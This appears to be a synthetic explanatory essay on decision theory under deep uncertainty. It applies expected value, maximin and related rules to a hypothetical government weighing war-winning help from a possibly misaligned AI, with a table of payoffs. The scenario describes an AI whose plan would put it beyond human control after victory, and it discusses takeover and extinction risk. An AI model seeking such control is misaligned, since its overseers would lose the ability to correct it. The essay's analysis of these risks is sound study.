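# Decision rules for accepting help from a possibly misaligned AI when the probability of misalignment is unknown

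## The choice, its payoffs and why its uncertainty is called deep

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose when the outcome is uncertain. In most textbook problems, the chooser knows the probability of each outcome. In the problem considered here, a group in conflict with a human rival can accept decisive help from an artificial intelligence (AI) that may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users did not intend and would reject. If the AI is aligned, its help wins the conflict. If it is misaligned, accepting may lead to something worse than losing to the rival. Nobody can give the group a credible probability of misalignment. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists, statisticians and policy analysts have proposed several rules for choosing without credible probabilities, but these rules sometimes lead to different choices.

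### A government losing a war

Suppose a government is losing a war. Its army has perhaps two months before the front gives way, and the general staff sees no way to change that. An AI system that plans far better than the staff has produced part of a campaign plan, enough to convince the generals that the whole plan would win. The system will provide the rest if the army lets it direct supply lines and communications. The generals can check individual steps of the plan but not their combined effect. Some suspect that the depots, relays and automated factories that would win the war would also put the system beyond anyone's control afterwards. Refusing means defeat by an enemy whose terms the government more or less knows.

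The generals' case is hypothetical, but smaller decisions can have the same structure. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, who consults an AI route-finding tool. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, but that path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. The paper treats acting on such advice as a form of delegation, because the hiker has decided how to decide and left the choice of path to the tool. The generals would be delegating on a much larger scale, and correct advice could still lead to a bad result. A misaligned AI's plan might win the war exactly as promised, and the victory itself might lead to the catastrophe.

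The table reduces this to two options and two states of the world. A state is a fact the government neither controls nor knows.

| | The AI is aligned | The AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the help | 100 (victory) | 0 (AI-caused catastrophe) |
| Refuse the help | 40 (defeat) | 40 (defeat) |

The numbers are made up for illustration and are not estimates about any real war or AI system. Refusing yields 40 in both columns on the assumption that an unused AI has no effect on how the war ends.

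### What 100, 40 and 0 measure

The three numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly the government prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two kinds. Ordinal utilities give only the ranking, so the government could replace 40 with 90 and lose no information, since defeat would still rank between catastrophe and victory. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless. At even odds accepting averages 50, which is more than 40 but less than 90, even though the ranking is the same in both cases. The example needs interval-valued utilities, in which the differences between the numbers also carry information.

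Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure such differences. The method gives catastrophe, the worst outcome, a utility of 0 and victory, the best, a utility of 100. The government then compares certain defeat with a lottery between victory and catastrophe, whose odds are adjusted until it is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at a 40 per cent chance of victory and a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, defeat has a utility of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40. The method assumes that the government values a lottery by its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its chance. Because the lottery's odds are stated, the 40 reflects what the government would gamble when it knows the chances, and has no bearing on how probable misalignment is.

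On this scale, the step from defeat up to victory (60) is one and a half times the step from catastrophe up to defeat (40). The zero only marks the bottom of the scale. A government that assigned 1, 3 and 6 to catastrophe, defeat and victory would express the same preferences, because the ratio between the two steps is the same.

Many readers will find 40 far too low. Someone who takes an AI-caused catastrophe to mean human extinction might put defeat at 99, and would then want a 99 per cent chance of victory before gambling. A people whose enemy intends to exterminate it might put defeat close to 0. Such people disagree about what is at stake, and would still do so if they agreed on the odds and the decision rule. The numbers also can't be used to decide whose stakes count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such utilities can't be compared between persons without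 further assumptions. A minister who could lose office and a conscript who could be killed might both put defeat at 40. The example avoids this problem by treating the government as a single chooser with a single scale.

### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

We can picture the government's uncertainty as a draw of one ball from an urn of 100. A black ball stands for a misaligned AI and a white ball for an aligned one.

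If the government has counted 30 black balls and 70 white ones, it faces risk. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that the most common technical sense of "risk" is a decision with known probabilities. The draw may still go badly, but the government knows that the chance of black is exactly 0.3.

Now suppose the government knows that at least 10 balls are black and at least 30 are white, but has no information about the other 60. The chance of drawing black is then between 0.1 and 0.7. Decision theorists call this uncertainty about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity". A government in complete ignorance would know only that each ball is black or white, so the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1.

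Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gave the classic reason to think that ambiguity is more than risk with a less precise probability. He asked people to imagine two urns, one with exactly 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and a prize of $100 for drawing a named colour. Most preferred to draw from the urn with the known ratio when the winning colour was red, and also when it was black. No single probability explains both preferences. The first implies that they thought red less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same of black, but the two probabilities must add up to one. The bets were hypothetical and the respondents were mostly people at academic seminars, so the results are poor evidence about the general public. However, several respondents were leading decision theorists who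 stood by their answers after seeing the conflict, which suggests that confusion is not the only reason people treat the two urns differently.

The government in the running example faces a situation like the partly counted urn. If it had to name one probability of misalignment, it would say 0.3, its best-guess probability. Its evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.1 to 0.7, its probability range.

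Different fields use different terms for uncertainty of this kind, which causes confusion. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat "ambiguity", "deep uncertainty" and "Knightian uncertainty" as synonyms. The last is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that can't be measured. According to Manski, "Knightian uncertainty" is the term used in macroeconomics and "deep uncertainty" the one used in climate science. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses "ignorance" for any case in which the chooser lacks probabilities for some of the possible outcomes, which is broader than the complete ignorance in the example of the uncounted urn. Benk and Sokol reserve "uncertainty" on its own for situations so ill-defined that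 nobody can list the possible outcomes.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) quotes the *Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science*, which says deep uncertainty arises when one can "enumerate multiple plausible alternatives without being able to rank" them by perceived likelihood, or when "what is known is only that we do not know". The war example meets the first condition. Ministers can list the outcomes, but their range for the probability of misalignment runs from well below one half to well above it, so they cannot tell from the evidence whether the AI is more likely to be aligned or misaligned. A range of 0.1 to 0.4 would fail this strict test, because aligned would be the more likely state throughout. A looser definition is more useful here. Uncertainty is deep when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot credibly state their probabilities.

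Analysts in this field also count disagreement as a source of deep uncertainty. If the head of intelligence puts the probability of misalignment at 0.1, the chief scientist puts it at 0.7, and neither can show the other to be wrong, the cabinet has no agreed probability to work with, however sure each of them feels. Whether better evidence could bring them to agree is an empirical question, separate from what they should do while they still disagree.

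### Why dominance does not settle it

Dominitz and Manski describe choice under uncertainty as a two-step procedure. The first step, which needs no probabilities, is to eliminate every dominated option. If w(c, s) is the payoff of option c in state s, then option d dominates option c when w(d, s) is at least as high as w(c, s) in every state and higher in at least one. Almost all researchers agree on this step, because a dominated option is worse than the option that dominates it in at least one state and better in none.

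Suppose the government could also wait until the front had collapsed and then refuse, which would yield 30 in either state. Refusing at once yields 40 in either state, so it dominates refusing late, and the government can rule out refusing late without estimating the AI's aims.

Accepting yields 100 if the AI is aligned and 0 if it is misaligned, while refusing at once yields 40 either way. Each option is better in one state, so neither dominates.

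This depends on how bad defeat is. If defeat were as bad as the catastrophe, with both at 0, accepting would dominate because it would be better in the aligned state and no worse in the misaligned one. Gustafsson distinguishes two principles that give different results in this case. His weak principle favours an option only if it is better in every state, so it would favour neither option. His strong principle requires only that the option be at least as good in every state and better in some, so it would favour accepting. If even an aligned AI's help were useless, so that accepting yielded 40 in the aligned state and 0 in the misaligned one, refusing would dominate. The government has a dilemma because defeat is bad enough to make victory worth a gamble but still better than the catastrophe.

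Dominance reasoning also requires the states to be independent of the choice. If accepting the offer could make an aligned AI misaligned, perhaps because commanding an army changed its aims, comparing the table column by column would be misleading. The example assumes that the AI's aims are already fixed when the offer arrives.

The remaining step is to choose among the options that survive, and it requires a further rule. Dominitz and Manski hold that no rule is best here and that there are at most reasonable ones. Five answers have serious defenders:

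- A government that follows expected value multiplies each payoff by its best-guess probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total.
- A government that follows maximin looks only at the worst possible outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
- A government that follows minimax regret works out how far each option falls short of the best available option in each state, and takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.
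- An ambiguity-averse government marks an option down when its value depends on probabilities nobody knows, for example by giving it the lowest expected value it has anywhere in the probability range.
- A government that uses robust decision making tries its options against a large set of plausible futures and looks for one that is good enough in as many of them as possible.

### What the table leaves out

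The running example is simplified to two options, two states and a known payoff for defeat. Later sections relax all three simplifications. A real government could accept part of the help, test the system before committing itself, or delay its decision. Benk and Sokol would call the table a "small world", a problem whose states and consequences someone has already listed, and they argue that much of the difficulty of real decisions comes from making that list.

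How the states are divided can change the recommendation, even when the evidence about the AI stays the same. With no reason to favour either of the two states, a minister might treat them as equally likely, in which case accepting averages 50 and refusing yields 40. A colleague might split misalignment into two states, an AI that turns on the government during the war and one that waits until afterwards. If all three states are treated as equally likely, accepting averages about 33 and refusing still yields 40, so refusing becomes the better choice.

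Gustafsson presents this reversal, with other numbers, as the best-known objection to assigning equal probabilities, and then proves that the problem extends to any rule that meets four plausible conditions. The rule must respect strong dominance. Its rankings must be transitive, so that if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. Adding a new option must not change how two old ones compare. And if two options differ only in that the payoffs of two states are swapped, and neither state is more probable than the other, the rule must rank the options equally. No rule can meet all four conditions and also keep its rankings unchanged whenever a state is split into duplicates. Anyone using a rule that meets all four therefore has to decide what counts as one state. There is no obvious answer for "the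 AI is misaligned", because the phrase covers both a system that would try to get a little more computing power than it should have and one that would try to take over the country.

The payoff of 40 for defeat is the least secure of the three simplifications. The government knows roughly what terms its enemy would impose today, but wars have often ended on terms nobody expected. The 40 also assumes that refusing keeps the AI out of the war. If the enemy then accepts the same offer, a misaligned AI could still cause the catastrophe, so refusing would no longer guarantee 40.

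## Expected value: act on a best-guess probability

A government that follows expected value treats its best guess of 0.3 that the AI is misaligned the same way as a count of 30 black balls in an urn of 100. Critics object that the government hasn't counted anything. Defenders reply that people with consistent preferences already choose as if they had probabilities, and that a guess they have thought about is better than one they have never examined.

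### The case for using a guess

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He assumed no probabilities and started from preferences among acts, where an act is a list of what would happen in each state of the world. He then set out conditions that consistent preferences should meet, such as forming a complete and transitive ranking. Another condition is the "sure-thing principle", under which a state should not affect the choice between two acts if both have the same result in that state. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as though they were maximising expected utility, with one particular set of probabilities for the states.

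Choices between bets determine the probabilities. Suppose a minister can bet, for the same prize, either that the AI is misaligned or that she will draw a black ball from an urn with a known number of black balls among 100. She would rather bet on misalignment if 10 balls are black, and on the urn if 60 are. If she switches at 30, her probability of misalignment is 0.3, even if she has never thought of it as a number. A minister with no switching point would have an incomplete ranking. One who preferred betting on an urn with 50 black balls both to betting on misalignment and to betting on alignment would violate the sure-thing principle, like Ellsberg's respondents.

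Savage's theorem is about consistency, though, and two ministers who put the probability of misalignment at 0.3 and 0.9 can both be consistent. The theorem gives them a reason to have a probability but doesn't show that either estimate is accurate. Critics also question whether someone with very little evidence about an AI's aims must be able to rank every pair of bets on them, as the theorem requires.

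Climate policy also lacks firm probabilities. In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome considered whether this was a reason to switch to something like a precautionary principle, and he thought switching would be a mistake. He advised keeping expected value theory, because it is well founded, and doing one's best with the probabilities and values. On this view, likelier outcomes should count for more even when it is hard to tell which ones those are.

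### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of misalignment, and let V, D and C be the utilities of victory, defeat and catastrophe. Accepting has an expected utility of (1 − p)V + pC, and refusing has a utility of D. The two are equal when

p = (V − D) / (V − C)

This is the break-even probability of misalignment. The numerator is what accepting gains over refusing if the AI is aligned, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes. In the running example it is (100 − 40) / (100 − 0) = 0.6. The government's best guess is 0.3, so accepting is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. Refusing is worth 40, so the government should accept.

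The 0.6 from the formula is just the odds of the lottery used to set the utility of defeat at 40. The expected value rule also assumes that we can use a best guess about the AI in place of the lottery's stated chances, and people who reject the rule usually reject this assumption.

The answer also depends heavily on how bad defeat is. At a best guess of 0.3, the verdict changes when defeat reaches 70.

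### Delegating to an agent with different aims

The running example summarises everything about the AI in one probability. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a person should let an agent choose for her if she is unsure of its beliefs and values, assuming that she and the agent both maximise expected utility. She has to consider the agent's accuracy (how well its beliefs match the truth), its alignment (how closely its aims match hers) and its reach (which problems and options are open to it). A misaligned agent can still be worth using if it knows more than she does or can do more.

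In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it yields 2 on average, so she opens it if she decides alone. Before choosing, Bob learns one value that the box does not contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would leave the box closed only if he learned that it did not contain 8, since −5 and 3 average −1. Alice would get 2.33 on average if he chose this way, so she should let him choose.

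But Bob has a bias that Alice cannot observe. He is equally likely to get 4 more than she does from an opened box or 3 less. With the first bias he opens the box whatever he learns, which gives Alice the same 2 she would get alone. With the second he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5, and Alice gets 1.83. Her average from delegating is 1.92, so she should choose for herself. Bob's information is worth 0.33 to her and his bias costs her 0.42. (The paper prints a worse score for Bob than its own list of outcomes supports, but the verdict survives the correction.)

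Greater reach can make up for a bias. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice can face only three boxes, while Bob can face those three and two more. One of Alice's boxes averages 2, one averages 0, and the third is bad enough to leave closed. If each is equally likely, she expects 0.67. Bob's extra boxes average 2.5 and 5, so he expects 1.90 across all five. Alice therefore gains 1.23 by delegating, and she would still gain if Bob were slightly misaligned and kept a fee of 1.

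The generals' case for using the AI rests mostly on its ability to win the war, which the staff cannot do. Herrmann and colleagues note that a principal should delegate even to an agent that is trying to harm her if the agent's worst option is better for her than her own best option. The government doesn't meet this condition, because the AI could cause the catastrophe, which is worse than losing the war without the AI's help.

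The condition for delegating every possible decision is much stricter than the condition for delegating one kind. Suppose that Alice, after learning exactly what Bob believes and wants, would still prefer option a to option b, and Bob would not. In at least one possible decision, that disagreement is all that matters, and Bob will get it wrong. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that Alice should be willing to delegate every decision to Bob only if no such pair of options exists, which is close to requiring perfect alignment.

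The same disagreements may do no harm in a narrow class of decisions. Suppose Alice thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and will have to accept or reject a bet on it at a price she does not yet know. Bob's probability of rain is 60 per cent when it is going to rain and 40 per cent when it is not, so his forecasts are far too cautious. Alice would be certain of rain if she knew his forecast was 60 per cent, but Bob would still turn down a bet that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Alice should still let him decide on any bet on rain, because on average he does at least as well as she would alone at every price, and better at some.

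The AI's war plan may not count as a narrow task. To win the campaign, the system would control supply lines and communications, and many later decisions would depend on them. The more decisions the government hands over with the plan, the closer it comes to delegating everything.

### Why one rule tolerates a 97 per cent risk and a 0.28 per cent risk

Two recent papers apply expected value to the question of how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of very advanced AI, and their conclusions are almost opposite.

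Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive today. He puts their average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, roughly the gap between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

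(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent, a threshold given by the break-even formula with values of 1,400 years for victory, 40 for defeat and 0 for catastrophe. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The threshold is high mainly because victory adds so many years. If victory added only 20 years, the break-even probability would be one third.

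Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97 per cent risk. He also considers more complicated models, including some in which waiting makes the AI safer, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who cares about humanity's consumption. Consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year without an AI takeover and might grow by 30 per cent a year if an aligned AI takes over. If a misaligned AI takes over, everyone dies immediately, which counts as zero. The planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year. The risk the planner will tolerate depends on θ, a measure of risk aversion.

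| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest tolerable probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 the realistic ones, because most estimates from people's economic behaviour fall there. At those values, almost no gamble of this kind is worth taking.

A risk-averse person prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists represent this with a utility function that flattens out, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Bostrom's basic calculation uses a function that does not flatten, so 1,400 years of life are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. In Growiec and Prettner's function with θ = 1.5, the utility of consuming C is 2(1 − 1/√C), where C = 1 is a subsistence level at which life is worth no more than death. Utility stays below 2 however large C becomes.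 Their results suggest that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which already gives 99.5 per cent of the maximum utility. Unlimited wealth could add only the remaining half of one per cent, so no growth rate could justify even a 0.5 per cent chance of losing everything.

The figure of 47,000 is hard to defend because it implies that a person could subsist on less than a dollar a year, given that average consumption worldwide is well below $47,000 a year. If today's consumption were instead 100 times subsistence, the same planner would tolerate a risk of about 6 per cent. This is still far below Bostrom's figure, but more than 20 times the published one.

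The next table shows the effect of the utility function by keeping Bostrom's lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years and changing only the function. The last three rows use Growiec and Prettner's functions, applied here to years of life, with one remaining year counted as no better than immediate death.

| Utility of x remaining years | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| x (Bostrom's basic sum) | 97% |
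| x to the power 0.74 (Bostrom's middle setting for risk aversion) | 93% |
| log x (θ = 1) | 49% |
| 2(1 − 1/√x) (θ = 1.5) | 13% |
| 1 − 1/x (θ = 2) | 2% |

Every row uses expected utility, and none includes the chance that the AI is misaligned. Two people could agree completely about the AI and still disagree about whether to accept a 10 per cent risk.

Which function is right is partly an empirical question. Bostrom takes his from health economics, where researchers have estimated how people value longer lives. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and a person would also reject that bet under his middle setting. Growiec and Prettner's estimates concern consumption. The value of extra consumption may well level off faster than the value of extra years, because there is a limit to what anyone can enjoy in a year. Bostrom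 also mentions an earlier model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the tolerable risk rose greatly once AI could reduce mortality as well as speed up growth. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI would lengthen people's lives or only let them consume more.

Both papers also extrapolate their estimates a long way. Nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400, and Growiec and Prettner warn that applying ordinary risk aversion to extinction is unexplored.

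### Risk aversion is not ambiguity aversion

In the war example, the 40 assigned to defeat already reflects the government's attitude to risk. A more cautious government might have assigned the same defeat 80, which would lower its break-even probability to 0.2. At a best guess of 0.3, it would refuse the help that the first government accepts, although both are following expected value.

This caution would be the same if the government knew the exact odds. Ambiguity aversion, by contrast, is a preference for known odds over unknown ones when the prizes are the same. Ellsberg's two urns offered the same prize, so the diminishing marginal utility of money cannot explain his respondents' choices.

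Suppose two AIs make the government the same offer. The first has a known 0.3 chance of being misaligned. The second's chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, with a best guess of 0.3. A government that follows expected value is indifferent between them, however risk averse it is, while an ambiguity-averse government prefers the first. A minister who raises her figure for defeat to 80 because she does not trust the estimate of 0.3 has confused risk aversion with ambiguity aversion, since that figure measures how bad defeat would be and her doubt is about the probability.

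### The objection from false precision

Some ministers will feel that by writing down a probability of 0.3 they are claiming knowledge they do not have. The mathematician Olle Häggström similarly says in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that there are no reliable estimates of the probability that releasing a new AI model ends in catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner call the published figures guesstimates and decline to choose among them.

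They avoid this problem by calculating the largest risk worth taking without saying how large the risk is. The government can do the same, because it only needs to know whether the probability of misalignment is above or below 0.6. The head of intelligence puts it at 0.1 and the chief scientist at 0.7. The average is 0.3 if the cabinet trusts the head of intelligence twice as much as the chief scientist, and 0.4 if it trusts them equally. Both are below 0.6, so it should accept in either case. Refusing becomes the better choice only if the chief scientist's estimate gets more than five sixths of the weight.

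This is a good reply when the whole range lies on one side of the break-even probability, but the government's range straddles it. If the chief scientist is right, accepting is worth 30 and refusing 40. The weights are also guesses, and a cabinet that cannot justify a probability may find the weights no easier to justify. Defenders of expected value have to rely on Broome's position that a rough judgement is better than none.

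Even a well-founded threshold can mislead if people apply it repeatedly. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would tolerate a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, and warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. At 2 per cent per release, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. Similarly, a government that accepted help from three unrelated systems, each with a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned, would have a 66 per cent chance that at least one was misaligned. It should assess the combined risk and payoffs of accepting help from all three.

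### The objection from future people

Bostrom's sum leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. If the catastrophe is extinction, it also prevents all the lives that would have followed, while people usually survive a defeat and have descendants. Suppose the government accounts for this by lowering the value of catastrophe from 0 to −900, leaving victory at 100 and defeat at 40. The break-even probability falls to 60 / 1,000 = 0.06, and the government should refuse.

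The result of an expected-value calculation depends heavily on whose interests it includes. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations matter as much as present ones, even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. He says the new paper sets that perspective aside.

This is an objection to the payoffs, not to the rule, since anyone who cares about future people can include them. But their interests may then outweigh everything else. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. With a conservative estimate of the number of future people, 10^16, it amounts to 10 billion. He gives the first figure serious weight but is unwilling to base a moral prohibition on it alone, because theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes.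 A probability of 0.3 is not tiny, so the government can avoid that dispute. It still has to choose the −900, with little evidence to guide it. A defeat that left a brutal regime in power for centuries would also harm future people, which would lower the 40.

Häggström now thinks the argument about distant generations is unnecessary because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

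### The objection from imposing the gamble on others

A patient who chooses risky surgery risks her own life. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that launching superintelligence would gamble with everyone's life and that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also doubts that most people want what the expected-value calculation assumes they want. He expects that they would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom offers a survey of that choice.

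Bostrom can reply that his paper makes no policy recommendation. Häggström finds this too convenient, and holds him responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first and consider future generations later. A better reply is that refusing the gamble also imposes consequences on people. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people already die every day, and many of them might have wanted to take it.

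But that reply doesn't settle who bears the losses. Bostrom notes in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, the calculation also favours a launch that few people would compare to surgery, one that is certain to kill 96 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each, because 0.04 × 1,400 = 56, which is more than 40.

The war example has the same problem. A neutral country that does not care who wins would put victory and defeat both at 100 and the catastrophe at 0. Its break-even probability would be (100 − 100) / (100 − 0) = 0. Its people have nothing to gain from the AI's help, so for them any risk of misalignment is too much. The government considering the AI's help could add their interests to its own, but it would first need a way to compare one country's utilities with another's.

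Including them in the calculation would still not mean asking for their consent. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would block almost any large project, and argues instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public. He suggests it would be reasonable to require the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. A government with two months until its front line collapses could not get that support, and its own citizens could not authorise it to risk the lives of people in the neutral country.

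## Maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad

A government can apply maximin without estimating the probability of misalignment, whereas following expected value requires at least a guess. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes the rule as ranking options by their worst possible outcomes and adopting the one whose worst outcome is best.

In the running example, the worst outcome of accepting is the catastrophe, valued at 0, and the worst outcome of refusing is defeat, valued at 40, so the government should refuse. Neither the value of victory nor the probability of misalignment affects this choice. The government would still refuse if victory were worth a million instead of 100 and it knew that only one such AI in a billion was misaligned.

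Maximin also needs less information about the payoffs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that the chooser only has to rank the outcomes. Maximin would give the same verdict whether defeat was worth 1 or 99, so the government would not need the lottery that set its value at 40.

Ignoring so much information can lead to strange choices. The same article compares an option that yields 7 in one state and 6 in the other with an option that yields 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first option, which gives up 8 in the first state to gain 1 in the second. It would do so even if the first state had a probability of 0.99, when the expected values would be 6.99 and 14.9. For this reason, defenders of maximin usually recommend it only in special circumstances.

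### When Rawls and Gardiner would use it

Rawls, writing about justice, imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society before they knew their place in it. He called this situation the original position. He says the principles he defended are the ones a person would choose if "his enemy is to assign him his place".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out three conditions that Rawls thought made maximin plausible:

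- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes the chooser can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree. He called maximin a rule of thumb and did not claim that it applied generally.

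In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to build a precautionary principle, a rule for guarding against serious harm before there is proof that it will happen. He recommends avoiding the worst case when those conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He illustrates the idea with a choice between two options with unknown odds. With the first, you either get $100 or are shot. With the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second because they would not risk being shot for another $50.

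Gardiner claimed that his principle matched people's intuitions about standard cases of precaution, including climate change. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this, arguing that several precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better and that no single scale of strength can rank these practices. If that is right, a person could be cautious about AI without accepting Gardiner's principle.

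### Why the war is a poor fit

The government only partly meets the condition about probabilities, because it can place the probability of misalignment between 0.1 and 0.7. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and places it on a continuum between known risk and complete ignorance. This range is wide and extends to both sides of the break-even probability, so the condition still gives some support to maximin.

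The government can hardly accept an AI-caused catastrophe, and a probability of at least 0.1 makes one realistic. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the worst outcome of the option maximin chooses must itself be acceptable. Losing a province in an orderly surrender might be acceptable, but a defeat followed by massacres would not be, and then both options would have outcomes the government could hardly accept.

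Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little about further gains is the hardest to meet. Refusing guarantees defeat, which the government values 60 points below victory. A government that puts defeat at 40 would risk the catastrophe if it knew its chance of victory was even slightly above 40 per cent, so it plainly cares about winning. It would meet the condition only if it valued defeat almost as highly as victory.

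Suppose the war were nearly over and refusing meant a negotiated peace worth 95. The government would then have little to gain from the AI's help, and maximin would be much easier to defend. But expected value would also recommend refusing, because the break-even probability would be only 0.05, below the government's entire range. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Greg Bognar made a general version of this point in 2011. He argued that assigning equal probabilities to unknown outcomes and maximising expected utility gives the same results as Gardiner's principle wherever that principle applies, and also covers cases where it does not. Critics reply that assigning equal probabilities creates an illusion of control, because it means treating a situation nobody understands as if it were a casino game. This is a fair objection to the method, but it includes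 no case in which the two approaches give different results.

The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. A minister who thought this about the catastrophe could care a great deal about winning and still refuse the AI's help. But she would also have to reject the lottery used to set the value of defeat if it included any chance of catastrophe, however small. She would therefore be rejecting the scale of 0 to 100 as well as the expected-value rule.

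### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections, in what he regards as ascending order of force. The weakest is that maximin is trivial, because people hardly need a theory to tell them to remove an unknown danger of catastrophe when they would give up almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein replies that real precautions rarely require so little. Gardiner thought climate change met the condition about gains because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein thinks following maximin there would mean much higher energy prices, with more unemployment and suffering. He also expects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice large gains in health, safety and wealth. The interesting question is therefore whether to follow maximin when it requires large sacrifices, and he says the case for doing so is far from obvious. The war raises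 this question because the government would lose it by taking the precaution.

A second objection is that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) accepted that the original position was a powerful idea, which he had used before Rawls, but objected to Rawls's use of maximin. The economist Richard Musgrave argued that people might well give up some of their guaranteed minimum for a chance of larger gains.

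The running example shows how extreme this risk aversion would have to be. A government that follows expected value and assigns defeat a value of 99 still accepts the AI's help when the probability of misalignment is below 0.01. To refuse at every probability above zero, as maximin does, it would have to value defeat at 100, the same as winning the war.

Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken because risk aversion is an attitude to gambles with known probabilities, and the defenders of maximin recommend it when no probabilities are known. However, he accepts a version of the objection for cases where the probability is known to lie within a range of small values. If new evidence showed that the probability of misalignment was between 0.001 and 0.002, the government would still refuse the AI's help under maximin, but would accept it under most of the other rules. Maxmin expected utility,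 a less extreme relative of maximin, is sensitive to the new evidence because it ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the range of probabilities.

The third objection is that uncertainty without probabilities does not exist. Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. Sunstein agrees that choices reveal subjective probabilities, but he points out that this is also true of his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars and strangers and can still face dangers whose probability nobody knows. He also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who said that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on the number.

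These examples show that a stated probability may have almost no evidence behind it, but not that a chooser should ignore it. Savage's theorem does not require the probabilities to be well informed, so a minister who rejects her own guess of 0.3 still has to say which of the theorem's conditions she would give up.

Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure uncertainty is rare, since regulators can often use past frequencies and can usually give a range when they can't. He largely accepts this, but replies that we are already living with some exotic cases. As an example, he asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. The government has some basis for its range of 0.1 to 0.7, so its case is less extreme than the ones for which he thinks maximin is most defensible.

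### Weighing the payoffs without probabilities

Sunstein proposes deciding whether to use maximin by asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what is lost by following maximin. He argues that regulators can often answer both questions even without reliable probabilities. They do need to know roughly how much better or worse each outcome is than the others, information that maximin ignores.

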